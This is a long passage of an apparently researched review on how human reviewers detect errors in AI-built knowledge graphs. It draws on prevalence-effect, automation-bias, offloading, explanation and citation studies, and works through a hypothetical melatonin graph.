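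Checking a link means judging a short written claim, and there is some evidence on how people do this. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports experiments in which people judged headlines in news feeds that were either mostly true or mostly false. They made more errors, and made them faster, on whichever kind was rarer, so in mostly true feeds they were more likely to misjudge the false headlines.

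If the same is true of links, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the errors in a more accurate graph. Suppose that 400 of the 2,000 melatonin links are wrong and the reviewer catches 80 percent of them, which leaves 80 errors. A better language model then builds a version with only 40 wrong links. The reviewer, now used to seeing correct links, catches half of the wrong ones, which leaves 20 errors, still fewer than in the first graph.

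If the reviewer finds 20 errors and assumes that they still catch 80 percent, they would estimate that the graph had 25 to begin with and that five remain, when 20 actually remain. The percentages are invented, but anyone who carries over a detection rate from a graph with more errors would make the same mistake.

The errors left in a better graph may also be harder to recognise, because improvements tend to remove the obvious ones first. The search experiments varied only how often targets appeared. A comparison of real graphs would mix the effects of rarity and difficulty, so a drop in the detection rate wouldn't show which was responsible.

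Several findings limit the prediction. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80 or 20 percent of displays. The 106 people who received feedback after every answer missed more targets when they were rare. Among the 98 who received no feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses but led to more false alarms, perhaps because people suspected that they were overlooking targets. Reviewers of a graph seldom learn whether their verdicts were right, so they may be more like the second group and reject too many good links.

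However, Fleck and Mitroff's participants got no feedback either, and the students who judged blood cells got none in the main part of the experiment. Both groups still missed more targets when targets were rare, but the researchers had told them how rare the targets would be. People may miss more because they know targets are rare, whether they learn this from feedback or are told. If so, telling a reviewer that the graph is "98 percent accurate" could itself lower the detection rate. This is a guess that would need a direct test.

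The difficulty of the task may matter too. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones, possibly because the task was fairly easy. As errors in a knowledge graph become rarer, a reviewer might still spot nonsensical links and begin to miss only the wrong links that seem plausible.

One kind of error can also be rare in a graph that has many others. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* draws on millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport scanning, in which players were very poor at finding items that hardly ever appeared. The melatonin graph might contain a hundred links with the wrong outcome and only one with the tablet and the hormone mixed up. A reviewer who has become good at finding wrong outcomes could easily miss that mix-up.

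Becker and colleagues found something similar when they tried to counter the low-prevalence effect. Participants made 250 searches, 10 percent of which contained a T. Adding 50 searches that always contained a T, and showing people afterwards where it was, raised detection in the real searches. When people had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added searches. Planting false links in a graph, which is also a way to measure the detection rate, may therefore improve reviewers' detection only for errors like the planted ones.

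### How students with a word list differ from a reviewer with a graph

A journal referee may never have opened the 150 melatonin papers, which makes errors harder for the referee to notice than they were for the students in the added-word experiments. The students had heard every real word on the list, and the faint signals that slowed them down came from comparing the file with their memory of those words. The referee can compare the file only with a general knowledge of the field.

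For a co-author who did read the papers, the greater handicap is the time that has passed since reading them. The students consulted their files less than a minute after typing them. Risko and colleagues expect people to be more easily misled after days or months, as earlier research on memory for events suggests.

The extra word fitted in because the words in the list were all unrelated. Risko and colleagues suspect that people would more easily notice "apple" in a list of words about sleep. A language model's errors usually fit in for a different reason, which is that the model builds them from the paper's own vocabulary. "Melatonin → increases → alertness" doesn't stand out in a melatonin graph. This also makes the reviewer's job harder, except when the error is bizarre.

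It was reasonable for the students to trust the file, because they had typed the lists themselves and had no reason to think that anyone else could change them. A reviewer who knows that a language model built the graph, by contrast, has good grounds to be more cautious from the start. That caution will help only if it affects what the reviewer accepts, and in the PaperTrail experiment lower trust did not change reliance.

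The students also thought they were taking a memory test, and nobody asked them to look for errors until the end, whereas a reviewer's job is to look for errors. Finding one wrong link early on works like the warning that Pereira and colleagues gave, and should make the reviewer more careful with the links that follow. In a very accurate graph, though, the first error may come late or not at all.

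Risko and colleagues only added items and didn't change or remove existing words, so their results aren't direct evidence of whether people notice a link with the wrong dose or a trial that the model left out.

The most important difference is that the students could not go back to the original. Once the recording had played, they had only the file and their memory, so even the most suspicious of them could at best make a good guess. A reviewer can open the paper and read that alertness did not change. The figures from these experiments are therefore a poor estimate of how many errors a reviewer will miss when checking links against the source. They are more relevant to links the reviewer accepts without checking.

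## Whether people also check less when an AI system is involved

The experiments in which students accepted an extra word did not involve AI. Several recent studies observed people working with AI, but most did not measure how much people checked.

### Automation bias before language models

In psychology, automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. People who do this give the aid's recommendations too much weight, check less themselves and adopt its errors, as Di Santi and Florida (2026) describe in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*.

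Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the older research in 2010 in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. People make errors of commission when they follow an automated aid's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the aid didn't point it out. The melatonin reviewer would make an error of commission by accepting the false link "melatonin → increases → alertness", and an error of omission by concluding that no trial left nurses groggy just because the graph has no such link.

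Parasuraman and Manzey also discuss complacency, which means monitoring an automated system poorly, typically while busy with other tasks. They report that both experts and beginners show complacency and automation bias. Practice didn't eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Much of this research concerned people who had to respond to alarms and advice in real time, whereas someone reviewing a graph can spend an afternoon checking ten links. The research gives a reason to expect reviewers to miss errors in a graph, but no estimate of how many.

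### Effort, skill and checking

Someone who saves effort on writing by using AI might spend it on checking, and someone whose arithmetic has become rusty might still catch a false statement about a trial. Reduced effort or skill in one task is therefore not enough to show that people check less, although studies of AI use are often cited as evidence that AI makes its users careless.

In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. Some of their effort had shifted from gathering material to verifying what the AI produced. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their effort and didn't test whether they had missed errors. The link between confidence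 in the AI and less critical thinking may arise because people trust AI most on easy tasks, which need less thought.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimated effort from behaviour. They recorded the screens and keystrokes of 40 freelance developers who built small web applications with AI tools. For each step in which a developer used AI, the researchers estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without it, and calculated the share of steps saved. Developers given one hour saved 45 percent of the steps, compared with 31 percent for those given four hours. The two groups reported nearly the same mental load, so asking them would not have revealed the difference.

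In general, developers who offloaded more to the AI understood their own code less well. A few offloaded a lot and still understood it, apparently because they used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task. A reviewer on a tight deadline will probably rely on the graph more, but we can't tell from this measure how many wrong links the reviewer would accept.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials of unaided skill, with 1,222 participants in all. In the first two, people solved fraction problems, some with an assistant that ran on the language model GPT-5. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The first trial screened out weaker participants in a flawed way, which may have exaggerated the difference between the groups. In the second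 trial, which corrected this, people who had been given the assistant solved 71 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for people who had worked alone throughout. The assistant group also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could be due to chance.

The third trial used reading comprehension questions, which are closer to a reviewer's work. People whose assistant had been taken away answered 76 percent correctly and skipped 8 percent, compared with 89 percent and 1 percent for the others. A reviewer who turns from the graph to a difficult trial report might likewise give up sooner. The fraction trials did not test whether people would catch the AI's mistakes, because Liu and colleagues had given the assistant the correct answers.

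Poquet, Nanduri and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Cognitive Offloading in LLM-mediated Synthesis Writing*, studied a task that resembles research synthesis. They gave 97 university students two texts with opposing views on predictive modelling in education and asked them to write an essay combining the two, with a language model available in the same window. The seven heaviest users sent the model about 25 prompts each and wrote 2 percent of their essays themselves, while the 51 lightest users sent two or three prompts each and wrote 80 percent.

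The number of prompts students sent was a poor guide to what work they had delegated to the model. The largest group, 41 students, sent only five or six prompts on average, but nearly all of these were requests like "Write me a 300-word synthesis", which left the choice of what mattered in the texts to the model. Another 17 students mainly asked what particular words and ideas meant, and wrote 91 percent of their essays themselves. Poquet and colleagues measured how much and what kind of work students delegated, but they didn't plant errors in the model's replies or record whether students compared the replies with the texts.

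When the melatonin reviewer asks the graph which trials measured alertness, they are looking up a fact, much as they might look up what a word means. But if they ask whether melatonin makes shift work safer, they are leaving the graph to make the judgement that the review is supposed to provide.

### Graph experts and queries that looked right

A study of LinkQ, the program that turns questions into queries against an existing graph, comes closer to addressing whether people check. In *A Preliminary Roadmap for LLMs as Assistants* (2024), 11 of 20 practitioners had wanted a language model to draw pictures from the graph during a conversation, most commonly "to increase trust in the LLM". Li and colleagues built LinkQ with pictures meant to help people judge when to trust the model.

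LinkQ's screen includes a state diagram, which shows what the program is doing, and a drawing of the query the language model has written. A table explains the entities and relations in the query. The results appear as a table and a graph, with a summary by the model.

Fourteen cybersecurity practitioners each used LinkQ for 60 to 90 minutes while thinking aloud. All had some experience with knowledge graphs and language models, eight rated themselves as graph experts, and three had helped in the early stages of developing the tool. They worked with Wikidata, which covers general knowledge, and BRON, which covers cybersecurity.

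Li and colleagues deliberately included questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong. In an earlier test, its accuracy had ranged from 92 percent on comparison questions to 54 percent on questions that combine two conditions. They told the practitioners at the start that LinkQ would make mistakes, and demonstrated one with a question about Harry Potter. Caution icons marked anything the model might have invented.

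Seven of the 14 people followed links to sources. To check where the 2019 Wimbledon champion was born, for example, they opened the entry for Novak Djokovic, confirmed that he had won that year and then looked up his birthplace. Five cross-checked related facts. When LinkQ gave Fergie as the member of the Black Eyed Peas who appeared in the film *Poseidon*, they looked up the band's members and the film's cast. Four accepted answers without checking further. One of them said, "it says it is. So that must be the answer." These counts add up to 16, so some people did more than one of these things.

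Outright acceptance was more common with BRON, because people felt they didn't know that graph well enough to judge. A referee who is new to melatonin research would be in a similar position.

Graph experts spent longer than the others inspecting queries, but they still sometimes believed wrong answers. They tended to trust an answer if the query matched their own idea of how to search the graph. One was certain, before running a query, that its answer would be correct. People with little graph experience almost never looked at the query first.

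Some practitioners noticed that an answer was odd but explained it away. LinkQ reported that *Gladiator* had won the Academy Award for Best Picture in 2023. One practitioner remembered that the film was old but reasoned that a recent sequel might explain the answer. Another asked about security weaknesses in Google Chrome, and LinkQ wrongly found none. The practitioner decided that this made sense for such a well-supported product, treating an empty result as evidence that there were no weaknesses. A missing link between melatonin and accidents could be misread in the same way.

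Li and colleagues suspect that the state diagram contributed most to this over-trust. It was the practitioners' favourite feature, and seeing each step seemed to persuade them that the model was carrying it out correctly. The graph view of the results is a less likely cause, because everyone preferred the table and nobody used the graph as their main view. Some thought the graph would be most useful in slide presentations.

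The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the pictures caused the over-trust. The same people might have accepted the same wrong answers from a plain chat window. Fourteen people from two organisations are also too few to say how common this behaviour is.

An earlier experiment did include a comparison, though with much simpler systems. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some participants saw the model's features and how much each counted, while others saw only its predictions. Seeing how a simple model worked helped people anticipate its predictions but made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suggested that the extra detail overloaded people. That result makes the suspicion about LinkQ's diagram more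 plausible, although a price formula is very different from a running display of a program's steps.

Some of the more sceptical practitioners trusted LinkQ because its answers came from graphs that already existed. One said, "I know LinkQ's answer isn't coming from its training." The distinction between what the graph contains and what the model made up is useful with Wikidata, but it doesn't hold for the melatonin graph, because the model wrote every link in it.

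The practitioners' ways of checking would also work less well in an AI-built graph. Opening the entry for a node, as they did for Djokovic, would only show more links made by the same model. Cross-checking two links helps if they come from separate readings of the evidence, but if the model misread a trial, both may repeat the mistake, so the reviewer has to open the paper itself.

### A graph that software extracted from papers

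In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) observed people using FoodAtlas, a graph much more like the melatonin one. Its makers used software to extract links between foods, chemicals and diseases from more than 155,000 scientific papers. The graph also stores the supporting sentence for each link that comes from the literature.

In the first of two studies, five graduate students answered quiz questions such as "What food is bad for edema?" They had a chat window, a table of the names the program had recognised and a table of the links it had retrieved. Lee and colleagues warned them that answers might contain errors, then deliberately introduced some. For example, they reversed the meanings of "positively correlated" and "negatively correlated" in the program's instructions and made it choose at random among the three best matches for a name.

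The students tended to read the answer first and then search the table for links that agreed with it. One checked "a couple of strings of information" and decided the answer looked right. Another skipped checking when the answer matched expectations, and said of the table, "that's all we have to believe." Looking for agreement is a weak test because a wrong answer drawn from a wrong link will still agree with that link.

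Lee and colleagues call this behaviour "consistent with over-trust in structured evidence", and the careful wording is justified. They had no comparison group, and they couldn't calculate a detection rate because the program generated its answers live, so the number of visible errors varied from task to task. Also, the planted errors were in how the program handled the graph, not in the links that FoodAtlas stores.

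In the second study, six people with food-science experience used a new interface that showed a summary of the evidence and a graph before the answer. The researchers planted no errors this time, but one participant found what looks like a real extraction error. The graph showed blueberries as containing curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric. The participant thought this improbable, opened the source excerpt and found that experimenters had injected the curcumin into the blueberries.

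Two of the six also thought the graph listed too few foods for heart disease, and noted that it lacked the doses and concentrations needed to judge the relationships. One of them found that the program had matched "heart disease" to "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. After correcting the match, the participant got much more evidence.

People do catch errors in machine-extracted graphs, at least when a link conflicts with something they know. A food scientist noticed the curcumin link, but a sleep researcher might not question "Melatonin → increases → alertness", because they could imagine that a well-rested nurse is more alert. Lee and colleagues also point to information that is missing from the retrieved evidence and unknown to the user, who would see nothing on the screen to prompt them to look for it.

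### The same AI reasoning as a graph and as text

Some controlled experiments have compared graphs with text, though the graphs showed an AI's reasoning about a puzzle rather than findings from papers. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, analysed results from 204 people recruited online. About half saw the AI's reasoning as text with headings and bullet points. The rest saw the same reasoning as a graph of linked claims, where each node contained a short statement and showed the full wording when they moved the pointer over it.

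Each participant worked through 15 puzzles. For each puzzle, they gave an answer, read the AI's reasoning and then gave a final answer. In five of the puzzles, the AI's reasoning supported a wrong answer. Some participants had verbal logic puzzles, such as working out when a person could have visited a park. Others had visual puzzles, in which they looked for the rule behind a pattern of shapes.

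| Effect of the graph compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right answer when the AI was wrong | 13 percentage points more often | 23 percentage points less often |
| Satisfaction | Lower | Higher |
| Reported mental load | Higher | Higher |
| Time per puzzle | No clear difference | 28 seconds instead of 37 |

On verbal puzzles, people who had the graph followed wrong reasoning less often, by 14 percentage points overall and 20 on hard puzzles, but there was no such benefit on easy ones. The benefit also seemed to depend on the person, and was clearest among those who said they enjoy demanding thought. On visual puzzles, people with the graph corrected fewer errors and rejected more of the AI's correct answers. They still found the graph more helpful than text, so their preferences would have been a misleading guide to which display helped them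 catch mistakes.

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to what each graph had to represent. In a logic puzzle, the error is in a step of the argument, and the graph sets out those steps. A visual puzzle requires the reader to compare the AI's claims with the picture, but the graph describes the picture only in words.

By that reasoning, a reviewer checking individual links may be more like the people who had visual puzzles. The evidence is in the papers, and the reviewer can't tell from an arrow in the graph that the trial behind it found no change. Tracing how the synthesis gets from "melatonin improves sleep" to "melatonin makes work safer" is closer to a logic puzzle, and the graph might help expose the gap in the reasoning. This comparison is speculative, since reading a paper is not like inspecting a pattern of shapes.

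In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that interactive graphs helped people find errors in AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems. Each of the 125 participants used one of four displays to judge ten solutions and locate any wrong step. Those with an interactive graph detected 85.6 percent of errors, compared with 73.5 percent for those with plain text, and were slightly faster.

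The graph came with other aids, including a summary of the problem, colour-coded quantities and buttons for moving through the steps. People who had those aids with ordinary text detected 80.6 percent of errors, so the graph format itself can account for only about five points of the 12-point gain. Errors may also have been far more common than in a graph review. Zhou and colleagues drew on a pool of 500 solutions, 450 of which contained an error, while someone reviewing a graph may have to look through 50 good links to find one bad one.

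These results rule out any general claim that a graph makes people less critical than text does. The content of the display also matters, because an AI's explanation of its answer can make the answer more persuasive without making it easier to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a preregistered experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less over-reliance. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), an experiment on checking answers that an AI had extracted from documents, explanations were also associated with poorer error detection.

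### How far the offloading predictions carry over

The best-supported finding that carries over to AI systems comes from the experiments in which students accepted a false word in their own file. Those students had no original to consult, whereas the LinkQ practitioners could follow links and the students using FoodAtlas could inspect the retrieved evidence. The LinkQ and FoodAtlas users had heard that their system made mistakes, yet some people in each group accepted answers after little or no checking. Being able to check, even with a warning, is evidently not enough to make everyone check.

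Neither study lets us predict how often this happens. If 100 of the 2,000 melatonin links misstate their sources, a reviewer might miss ten of them or sixty.

Research with AI gives less support to the prediction that reviewers will open fewer sources as sources become harder to reach. Half of the LinkQ practitioners followed sources that were a click away, but Li and colleagues didn't vary how hard the sources were to reach. They did find that people were less confident in answers they couldn't trace through links. A reviewer who meets a paywall might therefore question the graph's link instead of accepting it, or might feel less confident and accept it anyway, as people did in the PaperTrail experiment.

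The prediction about memory is still extrapolated from word lists and similar tasks. Liu and colleagues showed that people did worse on new texts after losing an assistant, which is different from forgetting texts they had already covered.

It is unknown whether people check a graph less because an AI built it, since none of these experiments varied who people believed had built the graph. Several LinkQ users who distrusted language models checked sources with particular care, so an "AI-built" label might make such people more thorough. But sceptics also relaxed once they believed that the facts came from a knowledge graph. If the term "knowledge graph" suggests a curated database, a reviewer might trust the melatonin graph as if people had checked it.

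An experiment on the label would need to record how many sources each group opened, along with each group's detection and false rejection rates.

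## What to look at when checking a link

A reviewer checking a link can read the whole paper or only the passage behind the link. They can also ask an AI system to explain why the link is right or to argue both sides, or they can just notice that the link has a citation and move on. Researchers have compared these choices for answers that AI systems gave or extracted from documents, but not for links in an AI-built knowledge graph.

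### The whole article, three passages or an AI explanation

Irons and colleagues ran the experiment closest to checking links. A language model filled in a table with five facts about each of three popular articles on threatened animals: where the study took place, what digital technology it used, what threatened the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. All 15 answers were right, so the researchers told the model to write plausible wrong ones as well. One article reported that feeding predators had cut nest losses from 53 to 22 percent. The wrong version of its main finding was that breeding success had risen by 35 percent. One of the researchers edited the wrong answers so that their style and level of detail wouldn't reveal that they were wrong.

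The participants were 162 members of the public in the United States. Each judged 15 answers, about 30 percent of them wrong, with one of three kinds of help. The first group could open the whole article. The second saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as closest in wording to the answer. The third saw an explanation written by a language model. The researchers told this group that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact they had asked the model to justify the answer, although its output sometimes contradicted a wrong one.

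| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer (correct judgements only) | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Detection rate (derived) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| False rejection rate (derived) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The AI explanation looks worthwhile if judged only by time and accuracy, because it nearly halved the time and the differences in accuracy between the groups were too small to distinguish from chance.

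The last two rows give a different picture. They are not in the paper, but they follow from its figures for accuracy and acceptance if exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong. Call the detection rate D and the false rejection rate F. People judge an answer accurately when they reject a wrong one or accept a right one, so:

accuracy = 0.3 × D + 0.7 × (1 − F)

They can accept an answer that is wrong or one that is right, so:

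acceptance = 0.3 × (1 − D) + 0.7 × (1 − F)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the right answers, which leaves:

D = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

For the group with AI explanations, this is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 40 percent. Putting D back into the first line gives F.

The derived rates are approximate because the 30 percent was an average. If the true share had been 28 or 32 percent, the detection rate with AI explanations would still be 40 or 41 percent, and the other two would move by about two points. Irons and colleagues also compared the groups directly on the wrong answers and found the same order as the derived rates. The group with AI explanations did far worse than both the whole-article group (by 1.18 standard deviations) and the passages group (by 1.78).

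### How a good accuracy score can hide missed errors

People who saw AI explanations accepted about 98 percent of the correct answers and three in five of the wrong ones. In their overall scores, the correct answers they accepted largely made up for the errors they missed. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 70 percent.

Accuracy is even more misleading when fewer links are wrong. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 melatonin links are wrong and that reviewers have the same detection and false rejection rates as these participants. Reviewers using AI explanations would be the most accurate, at 95 percent, but would miss about 60 of the 100 wrong links. Those reading whole papers would be 90 percent accurate and miss 26, and those reading passages would be 84 percent accurate and miss 19.

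It is doubtful that AI explanations even save time if the purpose is to find errors. Dividing the time per answer by the detection rate gives each group's reviewing time per error caught. By that measure, AI explanations took no less time than whole articles, and passages took about a third less time than either.

The participants were unlikely to notice the problem themselves. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements. The group with AI explanations rated their trust in the AI that had filled in the table at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups. But they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

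An AI explanation written to test the answer might have done less harm than one written to defend it. How much of the paper the AI reads would also matter. *PaperAsk* (2025) describes tests in which language models checked claims against papers, three at a time. Through a web interface, the models failed on 12 to 18 percent of the claims, partly because they tended to read the abstract first and stop if it seemed sufficient. When given the full text, they failed on only 1 to 3 percent. Newer models have surpassed these, but a reviewer who asks an AI for a second opinion should still give it the whole paper and ask it to judge the link rather than justify it.

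### Where three passages were not enough

Passages worked well overall, but they also led people to reject correct answers more often. The reason may be the kind of answer. Irons and colleagues split the answers into simple ones, such as the location, and synthesised ones, which listed or summarised points from across the article. The three groups were about equally accurate on simple answers. On synthesised answers, people with the whole article were more accurate than people with AI explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

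The two kinds of help seem to have led to opposite mistakes on synthesised answers. People given AI explanations accepted too many, while people given passages accepted fewer than people given the whole article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people preferred to reject an answer when the three paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm it. They planned this analysis only after the main one, so the finding needs repeating.

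The 81 percent detection rate for passages is also unlikely to hold for a reviewer of the melatonin graph. The participants were not scientists, and the articles were short and written for the public. Almost a third of the answers were wrong, and errors that common should have been easier to catch than rare ones. The wrong answers were also made up, such as one that put a Scottish study in Alberta, so the passages would not have supported them. When a wrong link uses the paper's own words, though, a search for matching wording can bring up a passage that seems to support it.

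The researchers also left out an article's results if the participant had not opened enough of the help provided. The detection rates therefore don't show how many errors get through when a reviewer never opens the evidence.

### Explanations and two-sided arguments

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied how explanations affect people who have no source to check. About 125 high school graduates judged an AI's answers to eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it produces while working towards an answer), a summary of that trace, an explanation supporting the answer, or arguments for and against it.

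| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference. One-sided explanations did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The groups with traces and with two-sided arguments were equally accurate overall, at 60.4 percent.

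The two-sided group accepted the fewest wrong answers, and accepting a wrong answer is the mistake that matters most to someone looking for errors. But they still accepted nearly half of them. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the seven-point gap between this group and the group with no explanation could easily be chance. Two-sided arguments are worth testing on knowledge graphs, but this result is weak evidence for relying on them.

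People were also poor judges of which explanations had helped. They rated 83 percent of the one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, more than any other kind. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers but judged only 56 percent correctly. *Explaining Too Much?* reports a similar result for 559 people solving logic problems. Those who saw a summary of the AI's reasoning trusted the AI more than those who saw only the answer, but solved the problems no better.

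A larger experiment separated the effects of explanations from those of sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each person saw some AI answers with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67 to 78 percent, and with wrong answers from 78 to 83 percent. Agreement with wrong answers was high because the researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong.

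Explanations were less persuasive when they contradicted themselves. One answer stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, but gave the figures as 213 million out of 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83 percent when it didn't. Only three explanations had contradictions, and the researchers hadn't assigned them at random, so the questions may account for some of the difference. But an explanation with figures gives a reader something to test, which a bare melatonin link doesn't.

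### Citations that nobody opens

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources had a better effect than explanations. Adding only links to sources raised agreement with right answers from 67 to 73 percent and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78 to 68 percent. Adding an explanation as well as the links brought agreement with wrong answers back up to 77 percent. The reason may be, as *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* suggests, that sources make checking easier, whereas explanations may only make an answer feel complete.

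Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had sources and ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that gap may be because more careful people were more likely to click. Most of those who opened a source for a wrong answer still got the question wrong, although the sources were generally accurate and relevant.

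Citations can also raise trust when they have nothing to do with the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real citations with random ones taken from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than real ones. Five citations did not raise trust more than one.

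To check a citation in this experiment, people only had to move the mouse over a number to see a web address. They did this for 193 of 1,976 cited answers, just under 10 percent. People who had checked a random citation trusted the answer about as much as people trusted answers with no citation. Ding and colleagues measured trust, not whether anyone acted on a wrong answer, and lower trust in a checked answer may partly reflect doubts that led people to check it. But the experiment is a reason for caution about provenance in a graph, because a paper's title beside every melatonin link could make the whole graph look better supported even if some titles belonged to the wrong links.

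Better displays can draw people's attention to doubtful evidence. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, gave 26 creative professionals a writing tool that used an AI-built knowledge graph of 162 documents. The tool's answers contained quotations with numbered citations. In one version, software compared each quotation with the source text and underlined it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial one or red for a weak one. Clicking a quotation opened the source at the right place.

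With this version, people hovered over citations or quotations about 21 times each, compared with three or four times without it. They paid more attention to doubtful quotations than to sound ones. They also opened an average of 2.6 sources, compared with 1.8 without it, though that difference could be due to chance. Only six of the 26 people clicked on any node in the graph.

The underline colours also helped identify wrong quotations. Of 1,340 quotations, 84 had yellow or red underlines. Xu and colleagues examined all 84 and confirmed that 79 were wrong. The language model had made up 37 of these and credited another 36 to the wrong source. A reviewer should therefore have software confirm that every stored passage appears in the cited paper, which takes almost no effort. A green underline shows only that the passage appears there, not that it supports the link.

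### When help makes checking cheaper

Experiments mostly found that explanations didn't help people see when an AI system was wrong, which puzzled researchers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task alone, many people will accept the AI's answer. Explanations should reduce over-trust only when they make checking much easier than doing the task.

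They tested this idea with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI picked an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In the first of five experiments, with 340 people, those who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers only in the largest mazes, 50 squares across. The researchers had expected it to help in medium-sized mazes too. In later experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer earned them more money.

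Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, made a similar argument about explanations in general. They listed 29 comparisons from earlier studies and judged that only five used explanations that let people verify the AI's answer. Those five were also the only ones in which they credited the explanation with helping people and AI together outperform either alone. This is suggestive, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

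Two of their examples show when a highlighted passage is enough to check a link. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that gives his birthplace, a reader who trusts the source can stop there. If it calls a film review positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Both passages are genuine, but the one about special effects can't establish that the review is positive overall.

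This account fits the results for passages well. Three paragraphs are quicker to read than an article, and they usually contain what a reader needs to check a location. With synthesised answers, the missing evidence could be anywhere in the article, so the passages save less work. In the mazes, by contrast, the highlighted route always contained everything needed to check it, however large the maze. Making a task harder therefore makes an AI's help more valuable only if the help includes the evidence needed to check it.

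The AI explanations are harder to fit with this account. They took the least time to use, yet people who had them caught the fewest errors. One possible defense is that the explanations made it easier to reach a verdict but not to check it, since they didn't show the evidence. That seems right, but it is an interpretation made after seeing the results. A proper test would first measure how easily people can check an answer with each kind of help, and then count the errors they catch.

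Effort also doesn't fully explain how people used citations. Moving a mouse over a number takes almost no effort, yet people still didn't check the citations in nine in ten cited answers. Perhaps they had little to gain, since they had asked the questions themselves and nothing depended on the answers. But random citations raised trust too, which suggests that people treat the mere presence of a citation as evidence. Making sources easier to open is therefore worthwhile, but it won't be enough if the citation has already reassured the reviewer.

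### One melatonin link, and when to open the paper

According to the sentence about the 32 night-shift nurses, they slept 24 minutes longer on melatonin but were no more alert on their next shift. The graph might contain two links from that sentence: "melatonin → increases → sleep duration", which is faithful, and "melatonin → increases → alertness", which is false.

A citation alone would make both links look sound, because the paper exists and is about melatonin in nurses. An AI-generated explanation might make the false link seem plausible with the argument that better-rested nurses are more alert, and a reviewer who hadn't read the passage would have little reason to object. A reviewer who reads the passage can tell within seconds whether each link is correct.

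The reviewer still can't tell from one sentence whether sleep was the outcome the researchers set out to measure, or whether half the nurses dropped out.

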